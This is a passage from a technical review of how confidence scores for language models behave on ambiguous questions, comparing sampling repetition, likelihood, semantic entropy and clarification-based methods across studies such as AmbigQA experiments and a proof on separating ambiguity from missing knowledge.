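On clear questions, the likelihood and repetition scores were about equally useful. Likelihood ranked answers slightly better, while repetition had the lower ECE. Repetition did better than likelihood on TriviaQA, and Cole and colleagues suggest, without having checked, that this is because some TriviaQA questions are ambiguous too.

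Repetition had its largest advantage on AmbigQA, although only about half of the questions in that test are ambiguous. Repetition's ROC-AUC was almost the same there as on clear questions, while the ROC-AUC of likelihood fell by 0.11. On SituatedQA, repetition's advantage was about 0.04, less than half as large.

Two other scores performed worse overall. Sampling diversity had a slightly lower ECE than repetition on AmbigQA and a clearly lower one on SituatedQA, but it ranked answers worse on all three ambiguous sets. P(True) was the weakest score on clear Natural Questions, with a ROC-AUC of 0.712 and a C@80 of 9%, which is partly why Cole and colleagues left it out of the tests on ambiguous questions.

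PaLM could also decline a question by answering "Unknown". When two of the six solved examples had that answer, it declined 27% of the clear questions but fewer than 5% of the AmbigQA questions, even though those were harder for it. Its accuracy on the AmbigQA questions it did answer was 45.7%, barely above its usual 44.8%.

On AmbigQA, most of the benefit of repetition comes from the first five samples. ROC-AUC was 0.769 with three samples, 0.801 with five, 0.815 with eight and 0.821 with ten. C@80 was 16.7% with three samples, slightly below likelihood's, and 24.3% with five. On the clear questions, repetition ranked answers less well than likelihood even with ten samples, and likelihood requires no extra samples.

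### Instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM

Cole and colleagues repeated the test on Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM given supervised fine-tuning on a large collection of tasks. Neither Natural Questions nor AmbigQA was among those tasks. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51.7% to 65.8% on the clear questions and from 44.8% to 57.6% on AmbigQA.

| Questions and score | ROC-AUC, PaLM | ROC-AUC, Flan-PaLM | ECE, PaLM | ECE, Flan-PaLM | C@80, PaLM | C@80, Flan-PaLM |
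|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, likelihood | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.141 | 0.098 | 44.2% | 70.7% |
| Clear, repetition | 0.830 | 0.797 | 0.103 | 0.137 | 45.4% | 71.2% |
| AmbigQA, likelihood | 0.731 | 0.698 | 0.316 | 0.356 | 17.4% | 27.3% |
| AmbigQA, repetition | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.120 | 0.137 | 26.2% | 52.9% |

Cole and colleagues write that tuning made both ranking and calibration worse when likelihood was the score. This is true on AmbigQA, but on the clear questions likelihood's calibration improved, with ECE falling from 0.141 to 0.098, and its ROC-AUC hardly changed.

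The paper also describes sampling-based scores as especially effective for instruction-tuned models. Its figures support this only for AmbigQA, where repetition reduces Flan-PaLM's ECE from 0.356 to 0.137 and nearly doubles its C@80. On the clear questions, repetition has a higher ECE and a lower ROC-AUC than likelihood after tuning. Repetition also got somewhat worse with tuning on both sets, by both measures, though it was still the better score on AmbigQA.

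Switching from one confidence score to another for the same answers raises C@80 on AmbigQA from 27.3% to 52.9%, so accuracy can't explain the gain. The rise from PaLM's 26.2% to Flan-PaLM's 52.9% could partly reflect accuracy, because Flan-PaLM gets more questions right. Even with a perfect ranking, C@80 can't exceed accuracy divided by 0.8, which is 56% for PaLM and 72% for Flan-PaLM.

C@80 depends strongly on accuracy. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM was 34.6% accurate on AmbigQA, about ten points below the 540-billion-parameter version. Repetition ranked the smaller model's answers nearly as well as the larger model's, with a ROC-AUC of 0.805, but C@80 fell from 26.2% to 3.4%. If ten points of accuracy can make that much difference, Flan-PaLM's extra 13 points could account for most of its gain over PaLM.

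### Is the improvement due to restating?

Cole and colleagues compare confidence scores under one prompt. Measuring the effect of restating would require running the same model on the same ambiguous questions with and without it. In their appendices, they vary the answer format, the model size and the option of "Unknown", but they don't make this comparison. Their results are good evidence for sampling as a source of confidence, but they provide little evidence about restating.

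Restating may even have made likelihood look worse than it is. A second, stricter marking of the same AmbigQA answers lowered both accuracy and likelihood's ECE by 2.9 points, as happens when confidence is below accuracy throughout. Likelihood must therefore have averaged about 0.13 for answers that were right 45% of the time. Both parts of SituatedQA show the same pattern. Repetition was overconfident, averaging about 0.57 on AmbigQA.

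Likelihoods this low would be expected if the score included long restatements. Flan-PaLM was probably underconfident too. For its ECE of 0.356 to come from overconfidence, its average likelihood would have to be about 0.93, which is hard to reach when outputs often contain a whole rewritten question. If it was underconfident, tuning raised the average likelihood from about 0.13 to 0.22 but raised accuracy more. This underconfidence would differ from the overconfidence that tuned models show on multiple-choice tests.

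Restating could also have damaged the ranking by likelihood. The model restates some questions and answers others directly, and a restatement lowers an output's likelihood by making it longer. A direct but wrong answer can then outrank a restated and correct one. This might explain part of the 0.09 ROC-AUC gap between likelihood and repetition on AmbigQA. A run without restatements would show how much of the gap is due to them.

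The closest the appendices come to testing restating is a prompt that has PaLM write a long explanatory answer before the short one. On AmbigQA, this raised repetition's ROC-AUC from 0.821 to 0.859 and halved its ECE to 0.061. But accuracy fell to 36.3% and C@80 to 21.8%, in part because some outputs reached the length limit before the short answer. These unfinished outputs may be easy to rank last, which would inflate the ROC-AUC. When the explanation came after the short answer, repetition's ROC-AUC and ECE were both slightly worse than usual. Cole and colleagues conclude that longer answers don't seem to improve calibration, which fits the results for the second format better than those for the first.

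They also acknowledge that they tested only one model family, gave the models no access to documents, and did little to refine their prompts. They left it to others to fine-tune a model for the task.

### Restating with GPT-4o

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2024), in *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?*, compared restating with direct answers, but they measured only the quality of the answers. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 1,000 questions from AmbigQA in four forms: the original; a rewrite by the model that starts with "what" and names the kind of thing asked for; the original with background information added by the model; and a rewrite by AmbigQA's human annotators. They scored each answer by its similarity to the reference answer, using a separate model that turns text into vectors, with identical texts scoring 1.

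| Form of the question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.759 | 0.692 |
| Model's "what" rewrite | 0.778 | 0.707 |
| Original with the model's added context | 0.789 | 0.710 |
| Human rewrite | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The model's own changes gave 16% to 30% of the improvement that human rewrites gave. Keluskar and colleagues found that added context helped when it was correct but often introduced irrelevant details, which lowered the average.

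Even these small gains may not come from resolving ambiguity, since 879 of the 1,000 questions have only one reference answer. Unlike the prompt for the original question, the prompts for both kinds of change also included an instruction to treat the date as 2018, when the reference answers were current. For a question such as who holds a record, that instruction alone could turn a wrong answer into a right one. The similarity score is also hard to interpret, since a wrong name can resemble the right one.

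### Writing out several readings

Cole and colleagues' method commits to one reading in each output. Other systems write out several readings and answer each one. Tanjim and colleagues explain in their survey that this is safer for the user, who may never find out if a system silently rewrites a question and picks the wrong reading. With a long answer that covers all the readings, the user can see them and choose.

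*Tree of Clarifications* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, built from GPT-3 and a search engine. The system retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-3 uses them to write possible readings of the question with an answer to each. The system then treats each reading as a new question and repeats the process, so the readings form a tree. For "what country has the most medals in Olympic history", one branch might specify gold medals and a branch below it the Winter Games. GPT-3 also checks whether each answer could be a correct answer to the original question, and the system removes the readings that fail. GPT-3 then writes one long answer from those that remain.

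Kim and colleagues tested the system on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions from AmbigQA with long reference answers. Their main measure, Disambig-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures whether a long answer contains the right short answer for each reading of the question. GPT-3 alone scored 24.2, and the full system scored 33.7.

Retrieval accounts for most of the difference. A version that retrieves passages and writes readings once, without a tree, scored 31.1. Its score fell only to 30.5 when Kim and colleagues removed the readings from its solved examples, but to 25.6 when they removed retrieval instead. Removing the readings had a larger effect on the wording of the long answers, which became less similar to the references.

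The check on each reading was more useful. The full process produced 12,838 readings, and removing duplicates left 10,598 with no gain in accuracy. The check then cut them to 4,239 and raised the F1 score of their answers from about 40 to 59. The check is related to P(True), the score that performed worst in Cole and colleagues' tests. It may have done better here because GPT-3 was given a passage containing the answer, while PaLM had to answer without one.

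*Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) applies the idea to translating questions into database queries, the older kind of system that Cole and colleagues used to define their two uncertainties. A user might ask for "the rating of each hotel" when the database holds both star ratings and guest reviews. One model writes out the possible readings, a second adds any that are missing, and a third translates each reading into SQL, a language for querying databases. The scoring does not depend on wording because one can run the queries and compare the results.

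The table gives results on Ambrosia, a set of ambiguous database requests, each paired with its valid queries. "At least one" is the share of requests for which the system found at least one valid query, and "all" is the share for which it found every valid query.

| Method | At least one | All |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt for all queries | 29.4% | 0.9% |
| Readings first | 81.9% | 16.9% |
| Readings first, with missing ones added | 84.4% | 18.8% |
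| Human-written readings | 75.2% | 49.0% |

The comparison with the direct prompt isn't a fair test of restating because the direct prompt used a general model with 8 billion parameters to write the SQL, while the other methods used a specialised coding model with 32 billion. Coverage also rose from 35.9% to 75.1% on clear requests, which had no ambiguity to resolve, and the stronger coding model is probably responsible for much of that increase. With a 7-billion-parameter version of the coding model, the full method found at least one valid query for 72.2% of the ambiguous requests and all valid queries for 10.9%. Both figures are still well above those for the direct prompt, but a specialised coding model would be better at SQL even at this size.

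Writing down the correct reading of a question doesn't ensure a correct answer. Even with correct readings written by people, the system found all the valid queries for only 49% of requests (last row of the table).

### A closer comparison

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, come closer to isolating the effect of writing out an interpretation. They gave the same Qwen3 models two prompts. Both told the model to think about possible interpretations and then list up to five answers, but only one required it to write the matching interpretation beside each answer. They used Ambrosia and Abg-CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage. They also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with a reward for finding all valid answers to ambiguous questions and for not adding spurious answers to clear ones.

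The figures are the share of ambiguous questions for which the output contained every valid answer.

| Model | Abg-CoQA, answers only | Abg-CoQA, with readings | Ambrosia, answers only | Ambrosia, with readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 35.8% | 45.5% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 37.4% | 31.7% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 39.8% | 45.5% | 8.4% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 55.3% | 50.4% | 5.3% | 12.2% |
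| Qwen3 4B, trained with the reward | 61.8% | 61.0% | 71.8% | 74.1% |

On Abg-CoQA, writing out the possible readings helped the ordinary instruction-tuned models and hurt the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. On Ambrosia it helped every model, but the small ones gained very little and did worse on clear requests. Qwen3 4B Instruct went from finding the right query for 58% of clear requests to 22%. After training with the reward, the format made little difference. Saparina and Lapata conclude that learning to reason about what the user wants matters more than the format of the output.

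Larger or more recent models still have difficulty. When prompted for readings and answers, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort found all the valid queries for 16% of Ambrosia's ambiguous requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 14.5%. The small trained model had an advantage because it had learned from other Ambrosia examples. On a second set of database requests, which it had not trained on, it found all the valid queries for 49%, compared with 38% for the untrained 235-billion-parameter models.

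### Do the samples cover different readings?

In the same paper, Saparina and Lapata found that repeated sampling often missed valid answers to ambiguous questions. They gave Qwen3 4B Instruct an ordinary prompt that did not mention ambiguity and drew up to ten separate answers per question. On Abg-CoQA, the share of ambiguous questions with every valid answer rose from 10.6% with one answer to 18.7% with ten. On Ambrosia, it stayed at zero, and the model kept returning to the same reading.

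If all the samples in the Jungle Book example took the question to be about the 1967 film, repetition would be about 0.9 instead of 0.54, and it would reflect only the uncertainty about the actor. PaLM's samples on AmbigQA may have varied more, since PaLM is a base model and rewards in post-training favour a single answer. But the tests also differ in their tasks and sampling settings, so they don't show that post-training is the cause.

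Samples that do vary cause the opposite problem, underconfidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with the number of correct answers to a question, while confidence based on agreement among samples falls. The effect is stronger in larger models, which alternate among more of the correct answers. Restating the question could help by showing which reading each answer belongs to. Cole and colleagues did not use restatements this way, because they pooled the final answers from all readings.

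### Newer uses of restated questions

Tang and colleagues reverse the order of the steps, so that the model answers before it restates the question. In their method, CircleClar, a model first lists all plausible answers to a question, several times over. For each answer, it then writes a version of the question that has that answer and lacks the original's ambiguity, and answers this new version several times. CircleClar keeps the original answer only if it is the most frequent response to the new version and its share of the responses reaches a set threshold. For "Scarlett Johansson", the model might write a question about the 2016 film and then need to give her name again.

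The share of repeats that return to the same answer is a form of sampling repetition, applied to one reading of the question. Tang and colleagues use it to decide which answers a model can reliably produce, but they don't report its calibration. On 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, they compared this method with a single request for all plausible answers. They scored each set of answers by F1, from 0 to 100, against the valid answers the model could give when it received a human-written clarification.

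| Model | One list of answers | CircleClar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.9 | 49.3 |

CircleClar's advantage shrinks from 22 points to 2 as the models get stronger. Its check mainly removes wrong answers from the list, and stronger models put fewer wrong answers there. The check can't remove an error that the model repeats every time or add a reading that is missing from the list.

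Other recent work uses clarified questions to measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from the wording. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) does this for individual phrases. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that no prompting strategy it tested consistently improved calibration in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions about medical images. Confidence from sampling was better calibrated overall than confidence stated in words. None of the prompts asked the model to restate the question, but as in Cole and colleagues' work, the choice of score mattered more than the prompt.

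In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) use restatements to alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They average the difference in activations between ambiguous sentences and their clear rewrites to get a direction associated with ambiguity. Adding this direction to the activations while the model answered improved calibration only sporadically.

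Nikas and colleagues' second method, DART, fine-tunes the model on question-answering tasks and penalises changes to its activations outside the ambiguity directions. They report large improvements in calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. DART improved calibration more than ordinary fine-tuning or the same method with random directions did, so the choice of directions seems to matter. The models included recent ones such as Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4, and the tests included AmbigQA and multiple-choice questions.

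It is less clear that DART works by making models better at detecting ambiguity, because the improvement comes mainly from reduced overconfidence, which would also help on clear questions. One example is a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born. Adding the ambiguity direction made the model describe this question as slightly ambiguous on the grounds that different people have held the title, even though "current" identifies the person.

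## Can a confidence score tell an ambiguous question from missing knowledge?

When a model's sampled answers disagree, the question may have several valid answers, or the model may not know the right one. As the Jungle Book example showed, the probability of the top answer can be nearly the same in both cases. But the model should ask which film the person means if the question is ambiguous, and look up the cast if it doesn't know the answer.

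*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem affects every score computed only from the model's distribution of answers.

### Two sources of uncertainty in one distribution

They start from two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, such as metformin and sulfonylureas, and some are more likely than others. Tomov and colleagues group answers by meaning and compare the model's distribution over the groups, p, with the true distribution, p*. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

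−Σ p*(a) ln p(a) = −Σ p*(a) ln p*(a) + Σ p*(a) ln (p*(a) ÷ p(a))

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution, which is zero when only one answer is correct. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the model's distribution matches the true one. Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as this divergence, so it measures the model's error.

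Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between two names.

| Truth | Entropy of the truth | Model's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both names are valid, 50/50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Only one name is right | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The value 0.693 is ln 2. The model is perfect in the first case and guessing in the second, but its answers look the same.

Entropy is a good guide to error when only one answer is correct. The error is then −ln p(correct answer), and a model that spreads its probability widely can't give the correct answer a high probability. With two possible answers, an entropy of at least 0.5 nats means that neither has a probability above 0.8, so the error is at least −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

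The guarantee for low entropy is weaker, because a model can be confident and wrong. If entropy is below 0.5, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.8. The loss is then at most 0.22 if that answer is right and at least −ln 0.2, or 1.61, if it is wrong. A model with a low average loss can't make many such mistakes. For example, if its average loss is 0.2 and 80% of its predictions have entropy this low, then at most 16% of those predictions can be wrong.

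Both guarantees disappear when a question may have several valid answers. For any distribution p over K answers, the error is zero if the true distribution is p. If the only correct answer is the one that p makes least likely, the error is at least ln K, because the smallest of K probabilities can't be more than 1/K. A score computed from p, such as sampling repetition, sampling diversity or semantic entropy, has the same value in both cases, so it can't tell them apart.

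Combining several models doesn't solve the problem. The usual method treats disagreement among them as a sign of missing knowledge. Suppose three models each give a different answer with full confidence. Their disagreement is as large as possible, but if the three answers are equally valid, the average of their predictions matches the truth exactly.

The proof concerns the worst case. It shows that any prediction is compatible with both a small and a large error, but not how often each occurs. Tomov and colleagues add in an appendix that the difficulty comes from not knowing how ambiguous a question is. High entropy would indicate ignorance if every question had one answer, and low entropy would if every question had many equally valid answers. Real questions are a mixture, and experiments have to measure how badly the scores do on them.

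### Tests with known answer distributions

Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p* to measure the model's error directly. They adapted two datasets, AmbigQA and MAQA, whose questions have several correct answers. A language model first reworded each question to request a single answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" The researchers then searched English Wikipedia for passages that contained a keyword from the question and one of the answers, and used a second model to check that each passage stated the fact. They found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

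The resulting datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. Wikipedia counts are only a proxy for the true distributions. Two other large text collections gave similar distributions, but Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown a model with unlimited training data would reproduce these distributions.

The table shows how well semantic entropy ranked questions by the model's error. Each figure is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the larger error has the higher entropy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. TriviaQA, which has one correct answer per question, is included for comparison.

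| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, tuned | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous questions as close to random. This description is fair for MAQA*, where the ensemble of three models scored even lower, at 0.50 or 0.51. On AmbigQA*, the base models' scores of 0.61 to 0.67 are poor but clearly better than chance. One reason is that many AmbigQA* questions have one dominant answer, so they are close to the case where entropy works.

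The scores got worse as the true distribution became more spread out. On the most ambiguous questions, several fell below 0.5, which means higher entropy went with a smaller error. A model that varies its answers to such a question is closer to the true distribution than one that repeats a single answer.

Semantic entropy was also less useful for larger models on MAQA*. For the base versions of Gemma 3, its score fell from 0.69 with 1 billion parameters to 0.52 with 27 billion, although on TriviaQA it rose from 0.78 to 0.93. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often lack the answers and give varied guesses, so high entropy does coincide with missing knowledge. Larger models can produce more of the valid answers, so more of the variation in their responses is legitimate.

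Instruction tuning also reduced the models' entropy to zero for most questions, including ambiguous ones, and moved their distributions further from the truth than those of the base models. This fits the earlier calculation that a reward for correct answers favours giving the most likely answer every time. The zero entropy also helps to explain the lower TriviaQA scores of the tuned Gemma and Qwen models, since a model that always repeats the same answer has zero entropy whether that answer is right or wrong.

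The proof doesn't cover methods that use the model's internal activations, so Tomov and colleagues tested some of these too. They trained small regression models, called probes, to predict the size of the error from the language model's activations (hidden states) as it processes the question. The probes reached 0.56 to 0.65 on MAQA*, somewhat better than most of the other scores but still weak. The researchers did not test verbalised confidence or P(True), which require a further request to the model and also fall outside the proof.

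### Questions that a clarification can settle

Tomov and colleagues restrict their argument to ambiguity that no clarification would remove. A request for one component of the fire triangle is ambiguous in this way because the person asking has no particular component in mind. Clarification could resolve a question about the snake in *The Jungle Book*, because the person asking probably has one film in mind.

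The algebra applies to both kinds of question. For the Jungle Book question, p* can be the share of askers for whom each name is the right answer, 0.6 for Holloway and 0.4 for Johansson. A model that knows both casts can match this split exactly, but a model that isn't sure who played the part could give the same split for a clear question.

But we can test a question of this kind as described earlier, by adding the missing detail and checking whether the answers converge. Once the question names one film, only one answer is correct, and the guarantees about entropy apply again. The proof does not rule out this test because it covers only functions of the answers to the original question.

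Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of uncertainty methods, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, that the border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what information the model has. Two classes that overlap on one measured feature may separate once the model has a second. Here, the year of the film acts as the second feature.

Tomov and colleagues say that more precise wording could resolve the ambiguities in the original AmbigQA. Their AmbigQA* results therefore suggest that the scores also do poorly on questions that could be clarified but have not been.

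### Comparing the answers to different clarifications

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, put this test into practice. One model writes a set of clarifications of a question. For "Who is the president of this country?", a clarification might specify that the country is the United States. A second model, which can be the same one, then answers the question several times with each clarification attached. The method pools all these answers and splits their entropy:

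H(answers) = I(answers; clarification) + average of H(answers, given one clarification)

The first term on the right is the mutual information, which measures how much the answers depend on the clarification. Hou and colleagues treat it as the uncertainty due to ambiguity. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the question is clear.

In the running example, suppose that the model gives only one wrong name for each film, and that the two wrong names differ. The clarified question about the 1967 film has answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.325. The question about the 2016 film has two answers at 0.5 each, for an entropy of 0.693. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, these entropies average 0.472. The pooled answers have probabilities of 0.54, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20, with an entropy of 1.145, so the mutual information is 1.145 − 0.472 = 0.673.

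| Case | Total entropy | Due to ambiguity | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 1.145 | 0.673 | 0.472 |
| Original question, model knows both films perfectly | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| Question that names the 2016 film | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The last two cases have almost the same total entropy, but the split attributes all of it to ambiguity in one and all of it to missing knowledge in the other.

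Hou and colleagues tested whether the first term could identify the questions that human raters had marked as ambiguous. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA and sampled ten answers from GPT-3.5 for each clarification.

| Method | ROC-AUC for detecting ambiguity |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 |
| Asking the model how likely the question is to be ambiguous | 0.550 |
| Mutual information, clarifications from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 0.671 |
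| Mutual information, clarifications from GPT-4 | 0.717 |
| Mutual information, clarifications from the dataset | 0.898 |

The quality of the clarifications matters a great deal, although the last figure may be too favourable. AmbigQA's annotators wrote separate versions only for questions they considered ambiguous, so the existence of those versions can reveal which questions were labelled ambiguous. Hou and colleagues note that many ambiguities in AmbigQA are subtle and become apparent only after reading Wikipedia. On a set of deliberately vague instructions they wrote, clarifications from GPT-3.5 were enough to reach a ROC-AUC of 0.813.

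The split is not exact. With GPT-4's clarifications, the ambiguity term averaged 0.67 for ambiguous questions and 0.28 for clear ones, where it should be zero. Some of the excess could be sampling noise, since two sets of ten answers to the same question will usually differ a little by chance. Some could come from clarifications that change the question instead of making it more precise.

Hou and colleagues also warn that the remaining entropy measures missing knowledge only if ambiguity is the sole source of irreducible uncertainty. A clarified question may still have several valid answers, as the fire triangle question does. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) treats sampling randomness as a third source of uncertainty, separate from ambiguity and missing knowledge. Hou and colleagues' formula includes that randomness in the remaining entropy.

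The method can also miss ambiguity. If none of the clarifications mentions the 2016 film, the mutual information is zero. It is also zero if the model names Holloway for both films, because it depends only on differences between the answers.

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, also use clarifications but measure entropy differently. Hou and colleagues count two answers as either the same or different. Walha and colleagues convert answers to vectors, so that two answers can be partly similar, and compute an entropy from the table of similarities. They call the result spectral uncertainty.

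On 200 AmbigQA questions, spectral uncertainty reached a ROC-AUC of 0.692 with the model Phi-4, compared with 0.635 for Hou and colleagues' method. With the larger Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 0.604 and 0.595. A ROC-AUC measured on 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.04, so the second gap could easily be due to chance. Both methods require up to 100 sampled answers per question in this test, ten for each of at most ten clarifications.

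Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, object to using a language model to reword the question, because the model has to interpret the question first and may settle on one reading without showing that there were others. They propose small mechanical edits instead, such as replacing a word with a synonym, expanding "Who's" to "Who is" or adding "Hey so" at the start. If these edits change the model's answers, the question is probably ambiguous.

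On ambiguous questions in conversations, the edits had a ROC-AUC of 0.615 to 0.650 for three models, compared with 0.493 to 0.560 for semantic entropy. On AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached, the edits did better than semantic entropy for one model (0.630 against 0.491) and worse for the other two. The objection is reasonable, but these results don't show that mechanical edits work better than good clarifications, which Chen and colleagues did not include in their main comparison.

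### Adding an estimate of ambiguity to error prediction

Clarifications make it possible to separate the two sources of uncertainty for each question, but they take a lot of resources. Learning from questions that people have already labelled as clear or ambiguous takes fewer. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) use such labels to improve predictions of whether an answer is wrong. They found that error rates rise steeply with semantic entropy when a question is clear but are similar at low and high entropy when it is ambiguous, so the score deserves less weight for ambiguous questions.

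They first train a classifier to estimate the probability â that a question is ambiguous. They also train two error predictors, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones, and combine their outputs:

predicted error = (1 − â) × output of the clear-question predictor + â × output of the ambiguous-question predictor

Both predictors take the same uncertainty scores as input but can learn to interpret them differently. On AmbigQA, the classifier had a ROC-AUC of about 0.73. For Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states alone reached 0.71 to 0.73, while each uncertainty score alone reached only 0.54 or 0.55. The information about ambiguity thus seems to come mainly from the hidden states, which agrees with Tomov and colleagues' proof that the answers are not enough.

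The main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which other researchers used to track calibration during fine-tuning. To compute it, one discards answers in order, from the most to the least uncertain, and plots the accuracy of those that remain. The area under this curve is then compared with the areas for random and perfect orders:

PRR = (area for the score − area for a random order) ÷ (area for a perfect order − area for a random order)

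A PRR of 0.5 means the score achieves half of the possible improvement over discarding answers at random, and a negative value means it does worse than random. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA.

| Uncertainty scores used | No ambiguity estimate | Estimated ambiguity | Human ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Probability of the likeliest sampled answer | 0.483 | 0.512 | 0.504 |
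| CoCoA (confidence in the greedy answer combined with its similarity to the samples) | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| All six scores together | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |

The ambiguity estimate raises the PRR of semantic entropy by 0.092, the largest gain in the table. The gain shrinks to 0.016 when the predictor has all six scores. Using all six scores without the estimate helps more than adding the estimate to semantic entropy alone (a PRR of 0.555 compared with 0.513).

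For semantic entropy, the classifier's estimate of ambiguity is more useful than the human labels it is meant to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues attribute this to a probability carrying more information than a yes-or-no label. The classifier may also pick up signs that the answer is wrong. The results on TriviaQA, where a language model supplied the labels, suggest this. For one of the six scores, PRR rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with the estimate but fell slightly, to 0.196, with the labels. If knowing which questions were ambiguous had produced the gain, the labels should have produced at least part of it.

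The smaller gains are also uncertain because Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their training settings by PRR on the same questions they used for the final AmbigQA results, which they acknowledge may have inflated the scores. Their method also requires training questions with ambiguity labels. The ambiguity estimate still helped models that had undergone Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a range of valid answers.

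Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, respond to the proof more directly by training two separate outputs on top of a fixed text encoder. One learns to predict how much human annotators disagree about an example, and the other the size of the model's mistakes. If three of five annotators choose one label and two choose another, the target for the first output is 0.67 nats. The proof doesn't apply because neither output is a function of the answer distribution alone.

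In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, the correlation between the two estimates fell to about zero with their method but stayed above 0.7 with standard methods. They caution that uncorrelated estimates can still be meaningless, so they also check each one against the quantity it should measure. The approach requires several annotations per example, and it produces a new classifier with its own uncertainty estimates rather than a way to interpret an existing chat model's answers.

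### Why sampling still worked on AmbigQA

Three studies used confidence scores to predict different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Cole and colleagues found that sampling repetition outperformed likelihood by the most on AmbigQA. Another study found near-random results on MAQA*, and a third found that semantic entropy failed to detect ambiguous questions.

| What the score has to predict | Study and score | Result (0.5 is guessing) |
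|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right for any reading | Cole and colleagues, repetition, AmbigQA | 0.821 |
| Whether the question is ambiguous | Hou and colleagues, semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.549 |
| How far the model's answers are from the true distribution | Tomov and colleagues, semantic entropy, MAQA* | 0.49–0.59 across all sampling and likelihood scores for most models |

Semantic entropy by itself scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on MAQA*.

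The scoring rule explains much of the difference. Cole and colleagues accepted an answer if it was right for any reading of the question, so a model didn't have to know all the valid answers or give them in the right proportions. An answer that a model repeats in most samples is fairly likely to be valid for some reading, while scattered answers often include wrong ones.

Tomov and colleagues' measure can reverse the verdict on the same answers. One of their questions asks for the name of one princess in *Frozen*, and the Wikipedia counts give Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. Consider two models:

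| Model's answers | Repetition | Share of valid answers | Error (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Elsa | 1.0 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Elsa 60%, Anna 30%, a wrong name 10% | 0.6 | 90% | 0.11 |

The first model never gives a wrong answer and has the higher repetition score, so repetition works well if any valid name counts as correct. By the KL measure, the first model has the larger error because it never mentions Anna, so repetition ranks the two models in the wrong order. (The first model's error is calculated with a probability of 0.01 for Anna, the value that Tomov and colleagues substitute for missing answers.)

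The mix of questions also differs. About half of the questions in Cole and colleagues' test were clear, and the guarantees about entropy hold for those. Repetition's advantage over likelihood also came partly from likelihood getting worse.

Under Cole and colleagues' stricter marking, an answer had to be correct for the reading closest to the one the model had written down. Repetition still had a ROC-AUC of 0.812. But the model chose the reading even under this rule, so an answer about the 1967 film counted as correct even if the asker meant a different film.

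## Do models recognise ambiguous questions, and do they say so?

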